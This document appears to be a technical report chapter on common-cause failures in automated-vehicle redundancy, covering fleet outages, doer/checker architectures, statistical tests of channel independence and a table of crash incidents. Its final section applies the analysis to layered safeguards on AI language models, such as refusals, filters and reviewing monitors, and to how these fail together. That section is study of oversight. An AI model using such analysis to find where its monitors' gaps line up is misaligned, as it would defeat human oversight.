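Local fallback, in which a car parks itself without the network, is the strongest remedy for a lost link. If 90% of the 1,000 cars can do this, the crews have to clear only 100, which takes two and a half hours instead of 25. The car needs a stored map or live mapping, a list of places to stop, and permission to keep moving for a few minutes without supervision. Driving unsupervised carries some risk, because nobody can warn the car about a closed road or order it to stop. But a car that was driving safely a second before it lost the link can usually drive safely to the next side street. Local fallback helps much less in a jam, where the side street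 is full, and it would not have helped in the Cruise crash, where the car's local decision was wrong.

**Varied responses** keep identical cars from all doing the same thing at once. After an outage, cars can reconnect at random times within five minutes so that they don't overload the server. They can also head for different parking places and go to charge at different battery levels. A developer could go further and run two independently developed driving systems, each on half the fleet, so that a fault in one stops only half the cars. This roughly doubles the work of proving the software safe, and the less safe system would still carry half the passengers. Keeping an old release on some cars takes less work, but those cars keep its known faults.

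**Fleet-level limits** cap the number of cars that may depend on the same thing. If a city wants every stopped car off the road within two hours, and the 20 crews can clear 80 cars in that time, the company would have to divide its 1,000 cars into 13 groups, each with its own servers and update schedule, or show that enough cars can clear themselves. Before a fireworks display, the company can charge its cars' batteries, keep cars away from the exits and accept fewer trips. These limits cost revenue on days when nothing goes wrong, so they are easy to relax as a fleet grows.

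The company also needs an alarm that counts stops across the fleet. If independent stops occur on average once every 10 hours across the fleet, three within ten minutes would happen by chance only about once in eight years, so a cluster like that almost certainly has a shared cause. The alarm should halt updates, stop new trips and call out the crews. It shouldn't order the remaining cars to stop where they are, because that would block a thousand lanes instead of three.

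Drills test whether people can carry out the plan. According to Koopman, Cruise staff didn't follow the company's written procedure for serious incidents because it was "too manually intensive". They first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. It took more than six hours for the crisis team to learn clearly what the remote assistance contractors knew about the dragging.

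In a useful drill, engineers would cut the cloud connection of 100 cars at the same moment, at night and with a safety driver in each, and count how many cars park themselves and how many stop in a lane. Volunteers in the back seats would press the SOS button, and firefighters would try to move a stopped car. The company should run the drill without telling the remote staff beforehand, since a real outage would also come without warning.

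## Choosing an architecture that limits common causes

The arrangement of computers in an automated vehicle determines how many parts a shared cause has to affect before an unsafe command reaches the brakes, though no arrangement can clear fog or correct a wrong map. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs for a Level 4 motorway system. The designs come from a working group of The Autonomous, a network of companies and researchers that the automotive supplier TTTech Auto started in 2019. According to Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024), the group considers doer/checker/fallback designs the most suitable and sees sufficient independence between the parts as a key challenge.

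### A command's path through four designs

In all four designs, complex parts drive the car or check the driving, and two identical simple units select which commands reach the actuators. If the simple units have no acceptable command, the car stops by carrying out a minimal risk maneuver that it planned and stored earlier.

In triple modular redundancy, three channels with different software each process sensor data, plan a path and calculate steering and braking commands. Two voters compare the results. Different programs rarely produce identical numbers, so the voters count results as matching if they are similar enough, and pass on one from the majority. If two channels stop sending results, the voters pass on whatever the third one sends.

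The channel-wise doer/checker/fallback architecture has one system that drives, one that monitors and one that constantly prepares a stop. The driving system sends its planned path to the monitor and to the selectors. The monitor checks the path against its own model of the surroundings and checks that the selectors received the same data. If it rejects the path, the selectors switch to the fallback, which also needs the monitor's approval. Any single failure ends the trip.

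Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback gives each driving system its own checker, called a safety gate. The selectors normally forward the primary system's commands. If the primary gate rejects them, a second system stops the car, provided its own gate approves. If the second system fails first, the primary system can keep driving.

AD-EYE has two channels. Channel 1 drives the car, while a supervisor in channel 2 uses simplified perception to calculate the limits within which channel 1 may operate. If channel 1 exceeds those limits, a separate fallback in channel 2 stops the car along a path that engineers validated in advance, but nothing checks the fallback's commands.

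| Design | Complex parts | What produces an unsafe command | A common cause that could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple modular redundancy | 3 | Two channels make similar mistakes, or the last active channel makes one | Two detectors both overlook a person lying in the road |
| Channel-wise | 3 | The system in control makes a mistake and the monitor approves it | The driving system and the monitor use the same wrong map |
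| Layer-wise | 4 | The system in control makes a mistake and its own gate approves it | A late clock misplaces a lorry for both |
| AD-EYE | 3 | Channel 1 makes a mistake within limits that are too wide, or channel 1 is out and the fallback makes a mistake | A voltage dip silences channel 1 and corrupts the fallback's data |

A cause that merely silences several parts leaves the car with the stored stop, which can also fail.

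### What the models found

Drago and colleagues modeled each design as a stochastic activity network, in which parts fail at random and the car eventually ends up in a safe or an unsafe state. Complex parts fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ an hour and simple ones at 10⁻⁶. In the baseline, 87.5% of the complex parts' failures are independent, and the rest can affect several parts at once. A failed complex part sends wrong output in 30% of cases and otherwise sends nothing. The stored stop works 85% of the time. For voting, the model adds disagreements between healthy channels at a high, medium or low rate (10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶ an hour).

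The comparison covers up to 35,000 hours of operation, almost ten years at ten hours a day, and then the state in which each car finally ends:

| Design | Safety up to 35,000 hours | Time until it stops operating | Chance of ending in a safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest overall, but declining | Fairly long | Similar to voting with low disagreement |
| Channel-wise | Next highest, and steadier | Short | Second highest |
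| AD-EYE | Below channel-wise | Short | Highest |
| Voting, low disagreement | Falls below channel-wise over time | Longest | Low |
| Voting, medium disagreement | Below AD-EYE | Long | Low |
| Voting, high disagreement | Lowest | Shortest | Higher than for the other voting variants |

The layer-wise design can be the safest for years and still often end up unsafe, because it keeps driving after it loses its backup and the models include no repairs. Another failure can then make it unsafe. AD-EYE and the channel-wise design try to stop at the first failure. In a real fleet, a workshop would normally repair the car long before a second failure, so the safety column is more useful than the last column.

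### The effect of the common-cause share

Drago and colleagues varied the independent share of failures from 80% to 95%, although their discussion gives the lower end as 85%. The designs' ranking by operating time stayed the same, and the split between safe and unsafe endings hardly changed in any design. The designs ran longer when more of the failures had a common cause. This effect was much weaker for voting with medium disagreement and almost absent with high disagreement, because disagreements ended many of those trips anyway.

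A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose three parts each fail at rate λ, a share p of their failures is independent, and every common cause hits all three. The first failure then arrives at the rate

3pλ + (1 − p)λ

With λ at 10⁻⁵ an hour, the average time to the first failure is about 34,500 hours if 95% of failures are independent and 38,500 hours if 80% are. Failures that come in clusters are further apart, so a design that stops at the first failure runs longer. Operating time is therefore a poor measure of the harm from common causes.

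The split between safe and unsafe endings probably stayed the same because of how the model treats a common cause. In the voting model, each failed channel becomes silent or erratic independently, and two erratic channels may still send different commands. At the baseline setting, two channels that fail together would both be erratic only 9% of the time. That may be reasonable for a voltage spike. But when two detectors overlook the same pedestrian, both channels stay active and report a clear road, so the unchanged split is no reason to worry less about shared blind spots in perception.

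Other settings mattered more. When Drago and colleagues raised the share of erratic failures from 10% to 50%, the layer-wise and voting designs ended in an unsafe state more often, with the layer-wise design affected most. The success rate of the stored stop affected AD-EYE and the channel-wise design most, which use it more. A developer who chooses either design should have good evidence that the stored stop works.

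All these rates are assumptions, based on preliminary estimates and guidelines agreed with the working group, and Drago and colleagues have not checked the models against real cars. The models also assume that the simple parts have no common-cause failures and fail only by falling silent. Two independent selectors would both fail within 35,000 hours in about 0.12% of cars, or about 0.45% if 10% of their failures were common to both. The models do not include a selector that sticks on the wrong channel.

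Two of the five authors work for TTTech Auto, which started the network behind the designs and the parameter guidelines. This is a reason for an independent check, which anyone can do because the models are public.

### Why voting struggles with learned errors

Voting works well against random faults, which rarely hit two channels at once. But two networks with the same gap in their training can outvote the one channel that detected a hazard.

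Making the channels more diverse reduces the risk of a wrong majority but makes disagreements between correct channels more likely. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane. One channel plans to brake, another to pass her on the left, and the third to pass her on the right. All three plans may be safe, but no two are similar, so the voters trigger the stored stop. Averaging the left and right plans would steer the car at her.

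Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, raise this problem as an objection to simply duplicating the main driving functions. Comparing the channels' perceptions instead of their plans doesn't solve it. Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, warn that diverse perception systems differ in many ways that don't matter, and that a strict comparison would stop the car because of these differences.

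The "high" disagreement rate in the voting models is only one in 10,000 hours, or one in 360 million votes if the channels vote ten times a second. That was enough to make voting the worst design for both safety and operating time. Diverse planners in city traffic would probably disagree much more often, although a voter could ignore disagreements that last only a fraction of a second.

### What a checker catches

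A checker avoids this problem because it only has to determine whether the doer's path is safe. It doesn't have to plan the same path, and several paths may pass. Törngren and colleagues recommend a simpler supervisor whose behavior engineers can predict. Such a supervisor also differs from a learned doer.

What the checker can catch depends on where it gets its picture of the road. If it uses the doer's list of objects, it can reject a path that passes too close to a detected pedestrian, but it can't detect one who is missing from the list. The checkers that Hanselaar and colleagues tested in simulation have perception of their own. The researchers inserted faults at speeds from 29 to 90 km/h and counted the crashes:

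| Inserted fault | Doer alone | Doer and checker | With a third, unaffected perception system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doer plans a dangerous path around an object it detected | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The doer misses an object | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The doer and the checker miss the same object | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The results follow almost directly from the setup, because the testers chose which parts would fail and gave the rest nearly perfect perception. The simulation therefore can't show how often a real doer and checker miss the same object. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no way to measure how much the unknown weaknesses of two channels overlap.

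*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) makes the related criticism that doer/checker designs depend on an ideal monitor to detect the doer's failures. It proposes several layers with different monitoring techniques, so that the car can keep operating if one monitor is faulty. However, the layers still need different sources of information to guard against fog or a wrong map.

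### A simple detector behind a learned one

The geometric lidar detector in the synergistic redundancy design backs up a learned driving system without sharing its training gaps. Because engineers can analyse this detector fully, Bansal and colleagues can state when it is certain to detect an obstacle. For the simulated lidar, an obstacle of height y metres at a distance of x metres is always detectable if

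y ≥ 0.037x − 0.034

The back of a saloon car, taken as 0.75 metres high, meets this condition up to about 21 metres away. An automated vehicle braking at 7.5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h. For a person lying in the road, taken as 25 centimetres high, the same formula gives less than 8 metres and a safe speed of about 38 km/h. The detector may well find both from farther away, but the guarantee doesn't cover detection beyond these distances.

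Bansal and colleagues tested the design with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 metres ahead and starting speeds of 18 to 144 km/h. They inserted faults that made the learned system appear to miss the vehicle. Up to the safe speed, the outcomes matched those of a comparison car that started emergency braking as soon as the run began, which still crashed when the stationary vehicle was too close to avoid by braking. Above the safe speed, the test car sometimes stopped in time, partly because false detections had made it brake early.

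The geometric detector was also fast, taking 7 milliseconds on average, compared with 69 for the learned system's main detection step. The safe speed in the guarantee is about 1 km/h too high because it is based on a delay of 10 milliseconds, while the worst times for the detector and its fault-handling software add up to 48.

Other limits matter more. The learned and geometric software ran on the same machine, so the test provides no evidence about shared hardware failures. If the learned system detects an obstacle but plans a bad path around it, the safety layer doesn't intervene. The guarantee also doesn't hold when fog blocks the laser light, and Bansal and colleagues suggest cutting the maximum speed to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog. They accept that the design causes more braking and lower speeds.

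### False stops and missed hazards

A false stop on a motorway can cause a crash, so false detections there are a safety problem, although Bansal and colleagues treat them only as a performance problem. In Hanselaar and colleagues' simulation, the checker falsely detected a pedestrian, which made the doer/checker car brake at 8 metres per second squared and abandon every trip, even though the doer was working correctly.

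Engineers can make a checker less sensitive, but then it misses more hazards. Suppose that the doer makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, and that one false stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. With invented figures for three settings of the checker, the crashes per million hours would be:

| Checker | Mistakes it catches | False stops | Crashes from missed mistakes | Crashes from false stops | Total |
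|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lenient | 50% | Every 1,000 hours | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Moderate | 90% | Every 100 hours | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Strict | 99% | Every 10 hours | 1 | 100 | 101 |

The strict checker catches almost everything, but the car is no safer than it was without a checker. However, the collision totals do not account for severity. Hitting a pedestrian is usually worse than being hit from behind, so a developer may reasonably choose a stricter setting than the totals suggest.

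Common causes limit how many of the doer's dangerous mistakes the checker can catch. If a wrong map or fog misleads the checker in 10% of them, no setting can catch more than 90%. Making the checker stricter would add false stops without preventing crashes from the remaining 10%. Raising the limit requires giving the checker different information.

Making false stops gentler also helps. If only one false stop in 10,000 led to a crash, the moderate and strict settings would each result in 11 crashes per million hours. One design in Hanselaar and colleagues' comparison gives the doer a combined picture of the road, which marks a space as free only if both perception systems agree that it is. The doer can then slow down or steer around a possible obstacle before the checker has to intervene. With the nonexistent pedestrian in the lane, peak braking averaged 0.6 metres per second squared, and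 the car completed every trip.

Hanselaar and colleagues designed the Safety Shell, which uses two or more channels that can each continue the journey. It calculates how long the car can follow its current path before only emergency braking would prevent a crash. In one run, channel 1 wrongly placed a pedestrian away from the road, while channel 2 placed him correctly. With 1.6 seconds left, the system kept channel 1 in control in case it corrected itself. A tenth of a second later, the system switched to channel 2, which drove on safely. Emergency braking would have started with 0.4 seconds left.

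Waiting avoids many false stops, but it requires early detection. If fog keeps both channels from detecting an object until half a second before the car must brake, the system has almost no time to work out which channel is right. Cars using the two-channel Safety Shell also crashed whenever both channels missed the object.

### The choice for the example car

The example car has only two channels, so it can't take a majority vote. A third learned channel would make voting possible, but it might have the same training gaps as the others. Voting would also fail at ordinary junctions, where two different actions can both be safe. At a green light, channel A drives on, while channel B, which can't read the light, stops short.

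A layer-wise design suits the car better. Channel A drives, and a gate based on simple geometry checks its path using lidar and radar, without the stored map or any learned software. Channel B stops the car if the gate rejects the path. Unlike AD-EYE, this design also checks the fallback, because a shared cause may already have affected channel B by the time it takes over.

The gate for channel B needs some equipment of its own. If it uses channel A's cameras, mud on the lenses disables both channel A and the gate, and the car is left with the stored stop. A separate radar for this gate would avoid that. Each gate also needs its own power supply and clock. With these parts in place, the gate for channel A would deal with some of the car's shared causes much better than others:

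| Shared cause | Does the gate for channel A stop the car? |
|---|---|
| Nobody is lying in the road in the training recordings | Yes, at low speed |
| The map shows an old lane | Yes, if an obstacle blocks the path, but not if the lane is closed and empty |
| The channels' shared clock runs late | Yes, because the gate has its own |
| Fog | Only if the radar can distinguish the pedestrian from her surroundings and the car has slowed down |
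| A flooded road | Probably not, because still water has no height for the gate to measure |

The car should also follow the channel-wise rule that the failure of any part ends the trip, at the next safe stopping place if the remaining parts can reach one. This prevents a car with the layer-wise design from driving for months without a backup. At Drago and colleagues' assumed rate, failures among four complex parts would end a trip about once every 25,000 hours per car, or once every 25 hours in a fleet of 1,000 cars.

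To keep false stops rare and gentle, channel A can receive the gate's list of obstacles and slow down for them early. But the gate must not depend on channel A's response, and its brake command should still work when the data link between them is cut. Engineers also need to check that a malformed message on that link can't crash both channel A and the gate.

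## Testing a claim of independence

Ordinary test driving provides little evidence that a backup channel, or a gate that checks another channel's path, fails independently of the part it protects, because joint failures are rare. If the example car's channels are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hazardous encounters on average. A team that has logged one million encounters will then almost certainly have seen no joint failures, but it would still have a 37% chance of seeing none if the channels failed together a hundred times as often.

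### How much data a proof needs

Gottschalk and colleagues start with a test in which nothing goes wrong. If a system fails with probability p in each encounter, the chance of N encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−Np). That chance drops to 5% when Np reaches 3, so claiming a failure rate below p with 95% confidence takes

N ≈ 3/p

encounters without a failure. For the example car's target of one joint failure in 100 million, N is 300 million.

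If the channels are independent, each has to meet only the square root of the target, one failure in 10,000. The team tests each channel at 97.5% confidence, so that both results hold together at 95%, and this raises the 3 in the formula to 3.7. With a correlation ρ, the joint failure rate is roughly ρ times the rate of one channel, which sets a much stricter requirement:

| What the team relies on | Failure rate each channel must meet | Encounters without a failure |
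|---|---|---|
| A direct test of the pair | No separate requirement | 300 million |
| Independent channels | 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 per channel |
| A correlation of 0.01 | 1 in 1 million | 3.7 million per channel |

With independent channels, the saving in test images grows as the target gets stricter. With a correlation ρ of 0.01, the saving levels off at a factor of 1/ρ, or 100, and the stricter confidence level and separate test sets reduce it to about 40. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one test image costs at least €0.78. At that price, labelling their 52 million images for two independent subsystems would cost about €40 million, and labelling the 37 billion images for a correlation of 0.01 would cost almost €29 billion.

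The team also has to show that the correlation is as low as it claims. Even if the true correlation is zero, the value measured in N encounters scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√N. To justify full multiplication, the team must show that ρ is no larger than the failure rate of one channel, which is √p if p is now the target for the pair. The margin of error z/√N therefore has to shrink to √p, which gives

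N ≈ z²/p

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and z² is 3.84. With p at one in 100 million, the team needs 384 million encounters, more than the 300 million for testing the pair directly. Only a positive correlation is dangerous, so a one-sided test with z² = 2.7 is defensible, but it still takes 271 million encounters. The test needs this many because the team can't measure the rate of joint failures until some happen, and independent channels would produce about four in 384 million encounters.

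A more modest claim needs less data, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much, because its approximation breaks down when the test is too short to contain joint failures. For a correlation of 0.01, the formula gives 38,400 encounters, in which channel A would fail about four times. Showing that B fails in at most 1% of A's failures takes far more, about 300 failures of A with B working every time, or 3 million encounters. Testing the pair directly for the implied joint failure rate of one in a million takes the same number, so reducing that number requires evidence other than ordinary driving.

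### A Bayesian estimate for correlated sensors

A Bayesian analysis calculates the probability that the error rate is below the target, given the test results. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) describes the unknown error rate by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After x errors in t hours, a becomes a + x and b becomes b + t, and the mean estimate of the error rate is (a + x)/(b + t).

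With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a standard choice when a team has no prior knowledge, the team needs 19.2 million hours of error-free driving to meet a target of one error in 10 million hours. With a = 1, it needs 30 million hours, the same as in a conventional significance test. Choosing a = 0.5 instead of 1 reduces the required driving by more than a third, so a developer should disclose the choice. The team must also fix the length of the test in advance, because extending it after an error biases the result.

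Berk and colleagues then consider three identical sensors that decide by majority vote, with the same target for the vote:

| Error correlation between the sensors | Error-free test driving |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 hours |
| 1 | 19.2 million hours |

The correlation matters so much because the model counts errors per measurement, at 20 measurements a second. A sensor with one error in 10 million hours has an error probability of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² per measurement. When errors are this rare, the correlation ρ is approximately the probability that another sensor errs when one has already erred. Even a correlation of 0.00001 makes errors in the vote about 7 million times as frequent as they would be with independent sensors.

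The model gives all the sensors the same error rate and every pair the same correlation. It replaces the car's fusion software with a vote and combines misses, ghosts and position errors into one rate. The test drive must also have the same mix of weather as normal use. In the paper's example mix, 5% of driving is in snow, so the 40-hour test would include two hours of it, too little to show whether snow affects all three sensors together. Berk and colleagues leave open how much driving it would take to prove a low correlation, though they expect it to take more than this test.

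Later work tries to reduce the effort of labelling. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes how to learn sensors' error rates from fleet recordings without a separate record of what was on the road. If a camera and a radar report a vehicle and the lidar doesn't, the lidar has probably missed it. A statistical model extends this reasoning to every combination of reports. It finds the right error rates only if it describes the dependence between the sensors adequately.

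Three sensors can produce eight combinations of "object" and "no object". The recordings supply only seven independent numbers, because the shares of the eight combinations add up to one. A model that assumes the sensors are independent already has seven unknowns, namely a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each sensor and the share of scenes that contain an object. Estimating the dependence between sensors as well requires further assumptions or data. When all three sensors miss a pedestrian, their outputs are also the same as for an empty road.

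Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, tested the method on simulated data, and *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth* extended the tests to real data. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied it to Waymo's public dataset. They got close estimates, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. The method may help find a sensor that performs worse than expected, but it isn't yet a sound basis for a claim about joint failures.

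### Counting failures in both channels

A practical test starts with a log that has one row per encounter and records the weather, the software versions and whether each channel failed. Both channels must run continuously, and the team must record their output before the selector chooses between them. Twenty images of the same pedestrian belong in one row. Gottschalk and colleagues count images as separate only after the car has moved 1 to 10 metres.

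The team should define a failure before it looks at the results. If channel A places a pedestrian 1.5 metres from her true position, that counts as a miss with a tolerance of one metre but as a detection with a tolerance of two. *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) helps testers state such choices, which makes results easier to compare. The record of which objects were actually present must not come from either channel. If channel B's lidar supplies it, an object that the lidar missed never enters the log.

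Next, the team should count how often B failed when A had failed, and how often A failed when B had. It then has to multiply each rate by how often the condition occurred, because a high rate adds few failures when the condition is rare. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) gives an example with assumed rates for a single car. In one experiment, the driving policy fails once in 1,000 hazards after a perception failure and once in a million otherwise. But perception fails only once in 100,000 hazards, so the higher rate adds just 1% to the policy's failures. A team testing two channels can count failures in a log instead of assuming the rates.

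A team can collect failures faster by testing in hard conditions. If channel A fails in one of every 100 foggy encounters, 30,000 foggy encounters produce the 300 failures that would otherwise take about 3 million encounters. The team then weights the result by how common fog is in service. Berk and colleagues describe a similar test-track method that measures how precipitation, temperature and light affect a sensor. It works only for influences engineers already know and can measure, and it captures combinations of them only to a limited extent.

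### Injecting a shared fault

Some shared causes are too rare to wait for, even in bad weather, so engineers have to create them. The same fault must reach both channels in the same run:

| Fault | How to inject it | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| Old map | Load the same outdated map into both channels | Whether either channel leaves the old lane in time |
| Clock shift | Move all time stamps by a growing amount | The size of the shift when the car reacts |
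| Wrong calibration | Turn the stored direction of every sensor by one degree | Whether any check outside the calibration process detects it |
| Lost link | Cut the mobile network while the car waits for an answer | Where the car stops, and whether it blocks traffic |

Possenti and colleagues' toolkit can repeat a fault over the same sequence of frames and label every affected frame. This makes it easier to inject matching faults into the camera, lidar and radar, and to rerun the test after a software change.

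Engineers can also inject errors after perception, without reproducing the faults that would cause them. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues altered the information that perception passes to the driving software. They ran 18,356 simulations of cars crossing an intersection without traffic lights, injecting errors in 9,661 and none in the other 8,695. Missed vehicles, blind regions, angular drift, phantom objects and delays all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the cars closer to other vehicles but did not significantly raise those odds.

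Phantom objects also raised the odds of a collision, so a log that records only missed objects is incomplete. The study covers one type of intersection, and the researchers chose how often to inject each error, so its collision counts can't be used to predict crashes on the road. It also doesn't compare two redundant channels. A developer could adapt the method by injecting an error into channel A alone, then into B alone, then into both. If collisions increase only when both channels have the error, the backup works against that error, but the developer would still need to find out how often both channels make it at the same time.

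### Withholding a channel and reviewing near misses

To test whether channel B is independent of channel A, engineers should replay recorded sensor data through the car's software with A's data removed and compare B's output with the original. If the output changes, B was using something from A, perhaps a list of tracked objects that someone added to improve accuracy. The comparison has to include difficult scenes, since B may use A's data only when its confidence is low. Engineers still need to run a track test afterward, because the car's path in a recording stays the same whatever the software outputs, so replay can't show how the car would have driven.

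The last step is to review encounters in which one channel failed and the other nearly did. Suppose channel B normally detects pedestrians at 45 metres, but at only 22 metres when channel A misses them. B still detects these pedestrians, but the shorter distance shows that they are difficult for both channels. A few dozen such cases can reveal dependence long before the first joint failure. The team should look for what the cases have in common, such as dark clothing or a wet road, and add it to the list of shared causes.

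### From the log to an upper bound

Suppose the example car's team has logged 1,020,000 encounters with an up-to-date map, including far more fog than the car would normally meet, and has run 300 trials with an outdated map. Fog accounts for 1% of encounters in service. Changed roads account for 0.0055%, the share estimated earlier from fleet data. All the counts are invented:

| Condition | Test encounters | A failed | B failed | Both failed | Upper limit for both | Joint failures per 100 million encounters in service |
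|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1,000,000 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 4.09 | 405 |
| Fog | 20,000 | 210 | 190 | 4 | 10.85 | 543 |
| Old map | 300 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 4.09 | 75 |
| Total | | | | | | 1,023 |

The upper limit is the largest average number of joint failures that would produce a count this low with a probability of one in 60. That probability is a third of the permitted 5% error, which is split equally among the three rows so that all three limits hold together with 95% confidence. The last column is the limit divided by the number of test encounters and multiplied by the condition's share of service.

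The pair therefore fails at most about once in 98,000 encounters. Multiplying the channels' average failure rates would have given about once in 80 million. Channel A alone would fail about once in 8,400 encounters, so the evidence supports a claim that adding the second channel makes the car roughly twelve times safer.

The four joint failures in fog also show the danger of relying on a significance test. Independent channels would fail together by chance about twice in those encounters, and four or more times in about one test out of seven. So a significance test wouldn't reject independence, even though the true rate could be more than five times the rate expected by chance.

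Testing ten times as many encounters in clear air, again without a joint failure, would reduce the figure in the first row from 405 to about 40. More testing in fog would help less because, if the observed rate is right, it can't bring the fog figure below about 200. To get lower than that, the team would have to improve the radar or slow the car down.

### What the safety case should state

Werling and colleagues see the difficulty with models such as the beta factor in estimating dependence from rare failures. One of their simpler examples, a lane-keeping test of 2,000 hours without a failure, shows why a safety case needs an upper bound. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, the average estimate is one failure in 2,000 hours, but the 95% limit is one in about 670. For the example car, the claim could read:

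> Channels A and B both fail in at most one in 90,000 hazardous encounters, with 95% confidence. The claim applies to the tested software, sensors and roads, provided that at most 1% of encounters involve fog and at most 0.0055% involve roads that have changed since they were mapped. It excludes faults in the selector, the power supply and the shared clock, for which the safety case gives separate limits.

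The calculated limit depends on the driving conditions, and would rise by half if fog made up 2% of encounters. A software update to either channel also invalidates the claim of independence until the team has repeated the replay and the fault injection.

The developer should decide before launch which events would make it withdraw the claim. At the claimed limit, a fleet would average about 11 joint failures in a million encounters, and would have 18 or more by chance less than 5% of the time. Waiting for 18 would take too long to be the only rule. The developer should also reopen the analysis after a single joint failure from a cause missing from the list, or if the share of A's failures in which B also fails rises. If the cause could affect the whole fleet, the company should restrict where the cars drive while it investigates.

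### Signs of a weak claim

- **The developer offers separate suppliers as proof.** Two suppliers may use the same chip, training images or specification. Werling and colleagues accept different sensors and separate training data as support for assuming independence, but an assessor still needs joint failure counts.
- **The developer reports no joint failures but not the number of encounters.** None in 10,000 encounters shows only that the rate is probably below one in 3,300.
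- **Each channel's failure rate comes from a different fleet.** The developer then has no count of joint failures.
- **The log contains only the fused output.** It hides every case in which one channel covered for the other, and these are the cases needed to calculate a conditional failure rate.
- **Engineers injected faults into one channel at a time.** This tests whether the backup takes over, but it leaves out faults that affect the backup too.
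- **The claim has no expiry.** If no update, new city or incident could withdraw it, the developer probably hasn't identified the conditions on which it depends.

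## What driving shows about layered safeguards on AI systems

Companies that build general-purpose AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, also rely on redundancy. They train a model to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, have a second model review its work, and send doubtful cases to people. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and compares the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but let harm through only where the holes line up.

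In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) calculate that ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten have a 1 in 10 billion chance of all failing if their failures are independent, and a 1 in 10 chance if they always fail together.

Driving is a useful comparison because investigators have reconstructed some of its joint failures in detail.

### Twelve driving incidents

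| Incident | What failed | Did one cause link the failures? | What held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, Tempe, 2018 | Uber's braking, Volvo's braking (switched off), the safety driver | Yes, Uber relied on the driver to cover for the other safeguards | Nothing |
| Cruise car hits a bus, 2023 | Prediction, then braking | Yes, all the sensors fed one predictor | Nothing in time |
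| Cruise car drags a pedestrian, 2023 | Tracking, then the safe stop | Yes, the stop relied on the same tracking | A wheel monitor, after 6 metres |
| Two Waymo cars hit the same pickup, 2023 | Prediction in both cars | Yes, the same software | Nothing |
| Tesla crashes in poor visibility | Cameras, the visibility alarm, the driver | Yes, conditions that can impair both the cameras' view and the driver's | Nothing |
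| San Francisco blackout, 2025 | Traffic lights, remote assistance, the emergency hotline | Yes, the power cut | The cars' own driving, in over 96% of long stops |
| Waymo car hits a child, Santa Monica, 2026 | Early detection | Yes, a parked SUV blocked the view | Braking, which reduced the impact speed |
| Baidu cars stop in traffic, Wuhan, 2026 | The cars' guidance, the safe stop, possibly the calls for help | Probably, a lost cloud connection | The doors, which let passengers out |
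| Waymo car passes a school bus after asking for help, Austin, 2026 | The remote assistant, then the car's own decision to wait | Perhaps, other traffic passing the bus | Nothing, but there was no crash |
| Waymo car hits a pole, Phoenix, 2024 | The map, the software's damage score | Apparently not | Nothing |
| Waymo car enters a flood, San Antonio, 2026 | The decision to stop | Only one failure is known | Detection and slowing down, which weren't enough |
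| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025 | The decision to stay stopped | Only one failure is known | Collision avoidance, according to Waymo |

In seven of the twelve cases, and possibly two more, a single cause linked the failures. The layers also failed in different ways. In San Francisco, the cars waited, the assistants fell behind and the hotline filled up, so a search for identical faults would have found none.

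In Santa Monica, a child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* cites Waymo's statement that the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. The investigation has yet to confirm the company's figures, but they show how a layer can be valuable even when it doesn't prevent an accident.

Waymo's school-bus violations in 2025 resulted from software designed to avoid holding up buses, according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. The software could classify a correctly stopped car as being in the bus's way and make it drive on, a fault that more sensors wouldn't have fixed.

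Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after the company said it had fully installed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer school holidays, and a citation requires somebody to notice the violation.

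### The failures a backup caught

Backups may work more often than the table suggests, because the public mostly learns about their failures. A crash produces a police report, a recall or a news story. If channel A misses a pedestrian and channel B brakes for her, the passenger feels a slightly firm stop and nobody outside the company hears about it.

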